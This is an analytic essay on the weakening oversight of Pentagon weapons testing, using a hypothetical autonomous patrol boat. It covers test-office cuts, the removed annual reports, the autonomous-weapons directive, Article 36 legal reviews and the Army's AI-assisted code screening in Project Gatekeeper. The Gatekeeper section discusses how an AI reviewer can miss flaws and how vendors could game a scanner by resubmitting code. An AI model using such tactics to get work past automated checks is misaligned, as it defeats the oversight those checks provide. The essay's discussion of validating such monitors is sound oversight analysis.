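Published counts of the office's oversight list differ because GAO counts every programme on the list in each fiscal year, while POGO counts only those marked for operational testing. The list also covers live-fire tests, which probably explains why GAO's totals are higher. In Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), two Democratic members of Congress start from the same 251 programmes as POGO but count slightly fewer removals.

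| Source | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, all programmes | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | 35% |
| POGO, marked for operational testing | 251 (May 2025) | 152 (August 2025) | 39% |
| Members of Congress | 251 | 157, from their count of 94 removals | 37% |

All three describe the list shrinking by more than a third within about a year. GAO's total had stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. Some of the programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the fall overstates how much oversight the Pentagon lost. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and a smaller staff has an obvious reason to decide that.

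For autonomy software, a bigger worry is the programmes that were never on the list. The Pentagon buys much of its new technology through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110, or about 14 percent, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO's briefing slides. The law setting out the director's duties doesn't name the middle tier, and action officers worry that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though they didn't describe any cases of this. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of these programmes.

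If the navy bought the patrol boat this way, its own test organisation could still test the boat thoroughly. But nobody outside the navy would have to approve the test plan, and a programme manager who wanted to cut the night runs past the skiff would have to persuade fewer people.

### The reports the Pentagon took off its website

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Readers now need a military access card to read them. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

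The security concern has some basis. One report might mention that a boat loses its radio link in heavy rain, another that its backup navigation drifts, and a machine can connect the two across thousands of pages much faster than an analyst can. But removing the old reports does very little to protect the information in them. Anyone could have copied them in the past 25 years, and POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO has since posted its own copies. The security argument is stronger for future reports, because the Pentagon could withhold sensitive details before they become public.

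One statute requires a version of each annual report that contains no protected information, and another requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. POGO says the removal appears to break both. Critics of the Pentagon disagree about how much readers have lost. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become much less informative than under earlier directors. The previous administration also tried to restrict them but gave up after public objections.

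The director can't stop production, but publishing test findings has much of the effect of a veto. If the director wrote in the annual report that the patrol boat misses unlit skiffs, a congressional committee could ask about it before paying for the next ten boats, and a foreign navy considering the same software would know what to test first.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

Arming the boat could bring in reviewers whose involvement doesn't depend on its price. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in weapon systems*) requires a senior review for most weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's (2026) letter to Hegseth, the weapon should work as intended, stay within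 geographical limits, allow people to stop it and resist enemy manipulation.

For the patrol boat, the reviewers would want to know how often the target recogniser mistakes a ferry for an attack craft, and in what weather. They would also want proof that the boat stops firing at the edge of its area or when the radio link fails, and test results against decoys and jamming. The navy can measure all of this without seeing inside the software. But the directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable data sources and design documents, and only the vendor has those.

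Like the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, the directive binds officials, not vendors. If the vendor refuses, the reviewers can withhold approval or restrict the boat to conditions the navy has tested. If an operator approves each target, the boat counts as semi-autonomous and the programme can normally avoid the senior review, although the directive's testing rules still apply. The operator's approval is a real safeguard when they have a minute and a clear picture, but it hardly helps if they get four seconds and a blurred image. A later update that lets the boat fire without waiting for approval would make it an autonomous weapon, even though its hull, gun and recogniser were unchanged, so the navy has to notice what the update does.

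The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported after the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. The same article describes a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had ever needed the review, or that those that did had received waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. The department has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected one.

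On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published one by early December. Gallego fears that a rushed revision will compress testing. The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing. It also says that companies must not be able to make material changes to an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help the navy lock the version of the software on its boats, but it wouldn't entitle testers to the training data.

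In June a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review a statutory requirement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the law would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central store of failures and near misses. A vendor could then no longer treat its recogniser's log as optional. The draft also gives the director of operational testing, whose office has 45 civilian posts, the large new job of ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies.

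### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies to weapons a state buys as well as those it develops, so a navy can't leave the decision to the vendor's lawyers. Britain and Germany have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review of new weapons, and a waiver under Directive 3000.09 doesn't remove that requirement.

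A military lawyer has to ask, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target or whether it strikes soldiers and civilians alike. For a shell, the answer depends mostly on how far it tends to land from its aim point. For the patrol boat, it depends on the mistakes the recogniser makes. Suppose the recogniser mistakes one ferry in 500 for an attack craft on clear days and one in 12 in fog. The lawyer could approve the boat for clear days and forbid it to fire in fog. If the vendor gave only an overall accuracy of 99 percent, the lawyer wouldn't know that this restriction was needed.

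The navy can get much of this information without the vendor's help. If it shows the recogniser 299 different ferries in fog and the software misidentifies none of them, that supports an error rate of at most one in 100 for ferries and fog like those in the test. It is harder to work out which other conditions to worry about without knowing, for example, whether the training images included the flat-decked ferries of the country where the boats will patrol. The lawyer also has to know when the vendor retrains the recogniser. Article 36 doesn't define "new", but if retraining changes which vessels the boat attacks, the earlier legal opinion was about a different weapon.

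The treaty contains no exception for trade secrets. If the vendor withholds so much that the navy can't judge what the boat would do, the navy hasn't made the determination that Article 36 requires. It should then leave the boat unarmed or use it only in circumstances the navy has tested. In practice, no outside body checks these reviews, states don't have to publish them, and the lawyer usually advises a minister or commander who can accept the risk anyway.

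Lawyers who review weapons also need to be independent of the people trying to field them quickly. In the autumn of 2026 Hegseth issued rules to speed up the purchase and use of weapons against drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a November version, the services must send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that leads the counter-drone effort. This may just keep the paperwork in one place, but it also means that a lawyer's doubts about a weapon pass through the organisation responsible for getting it into use.

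### When a supplier's tool does the checking

The Army wants to automate part of another review. Before a program can run on a military network, officials must grant it an authority to operate, which often takes months. Project Gatekeeper, which the Army unveiled in October 2026, lets vendors submit code to an Army platform for automated checks, and code that passes can move to a secure Army network. Harper (2026) reports in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* that the Army plans to add AI models to these checks, beginning with OpenAI's. Gabriele Chiulli, now the Army's acting chief information officer, leads the work. He wrote the 2025 memo about unassessed applications on the Army's command network, so he has good reason to want faster assessments.

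Gatekeeper checks whether code is safe for a network. It doesn't check whether a boat will hit a skiff, so a program with no security flaws could pass and still let the boat resume full speed when no operator answers. But testers of autonomy software will want similar tools, because a few engineers can't read several hundred thousand lines of code after every update.

Using a supplier's tool doesn't by itself compromise a tester's independence. Navies trust commercial radar to measure distances because they can check it against a buoy at a known position. The Army can check an AI reviewer the same way. It could plant 50 serious flaws in copies of real programs without telling OpenAI where they are. If the tool finds 45, a program with 20 similar flaws would probably still have about two after its vendor fixed everything the tool reported. The Army should repeat the test whenever OpenAI changes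 the model.

The supplier's interests matter more here than they do with radar. OpenAI also sells AI to the government, so the vendors it checks could include its customers and its rivals, and it shouldn't be the only judge of either. US law already applies this principle to people by barring employees of a weapon's contractor from taking part in its operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. OpenAI's model may also overlook its own mistakes if it reviews code that a vendor used it to write. Chiulli expects to open the system to other companies' models later. The Army could then have a second model check code that the first one wrote.

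Chiulli wants vendors to connect their own paid accounts to the scanner, so that only they can see its logs of their code. This meets a reasonable objection about secrecy, but if the Army is told only that a program passed, it has the equivalent of a one-page certificate. It could ask for the number, type and severity of the flaws without seeing the code. It should also limit or count resubmissions, because a vendor with repeated tries can learn what satisfies the scanner without fixing much else. The judgement is the Army's own only if its staff choose the checks and the pass mark, can read the findings, and may refuse a program that the scanner has passed.

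### Whether testing delays useful weapons

Hegseth argued for haste in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should risk wasting money on a failed product if that gets good ones to the troops sooner. The Defense Science Board's account of the long gap between requirements and final assessment gives his argument some support, because a boat may pass a test based on the threats of a decade earlier.

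But skipping the operational test moves risk from the programme to the crews, who would be the first to meet the flaws that Schmidt and Guertin warn a smooth demonstration can hide. Supporters of the office also say that testing causes little of the delay. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments, which it doesn't name, found that testing caused no undue delay. The letter from Senator Warren's office cites a December 2025 GAO finding that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely fail to involve testers early. If testers first see the boat when it is finished, any delay to fix the faults they find will look as if they caused it.

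How much delay is worthwhile depends on what the boats would otherwise be doing. Suppose that in a war they would save one life a month by replacing crewed patrols in mined waters, but there is a one-in-five chance that they have a fault which would kill ten people before anyone traced it. A three-month test would catch the fault four times in five, and a two-week test half the time.

| | Lives the test saves, on average | Lives lost to delay in war | Lives lost to delay in peace |
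|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month test | 1.6 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Two-week test | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that in peacetime the boats would save one life every two years. In war the short test is better than either the long test or none, but in peace the long test is clearly best. So neither a rule that always favours speed nor one that always requires the full test is right in both cases.

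Under Hegseth's counter-drone rules, reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk, and officials must report any delay or denial to the task force as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Recording delays is sensible as far as it goes. The rules also create a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, which saves time without giving up any evidence because two bases don't have to investigate the same weapon from scratch. But the published accounts include no matching requirement to report the risk of approving a weapon with half its tests missing, so most reviewers would learn to approve.

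The navy could require the fleet commander to estimate the harm from each month without the boats, and the independent testers to estimate how likely a serious fault is and how much another month of testing would reduce that risk. A named official would then decide whether to field the boats and sign the decision. A programme manager who supplied all the estimates would probably choose ones that showed the boats would be ready by June, even if they needed more testing.
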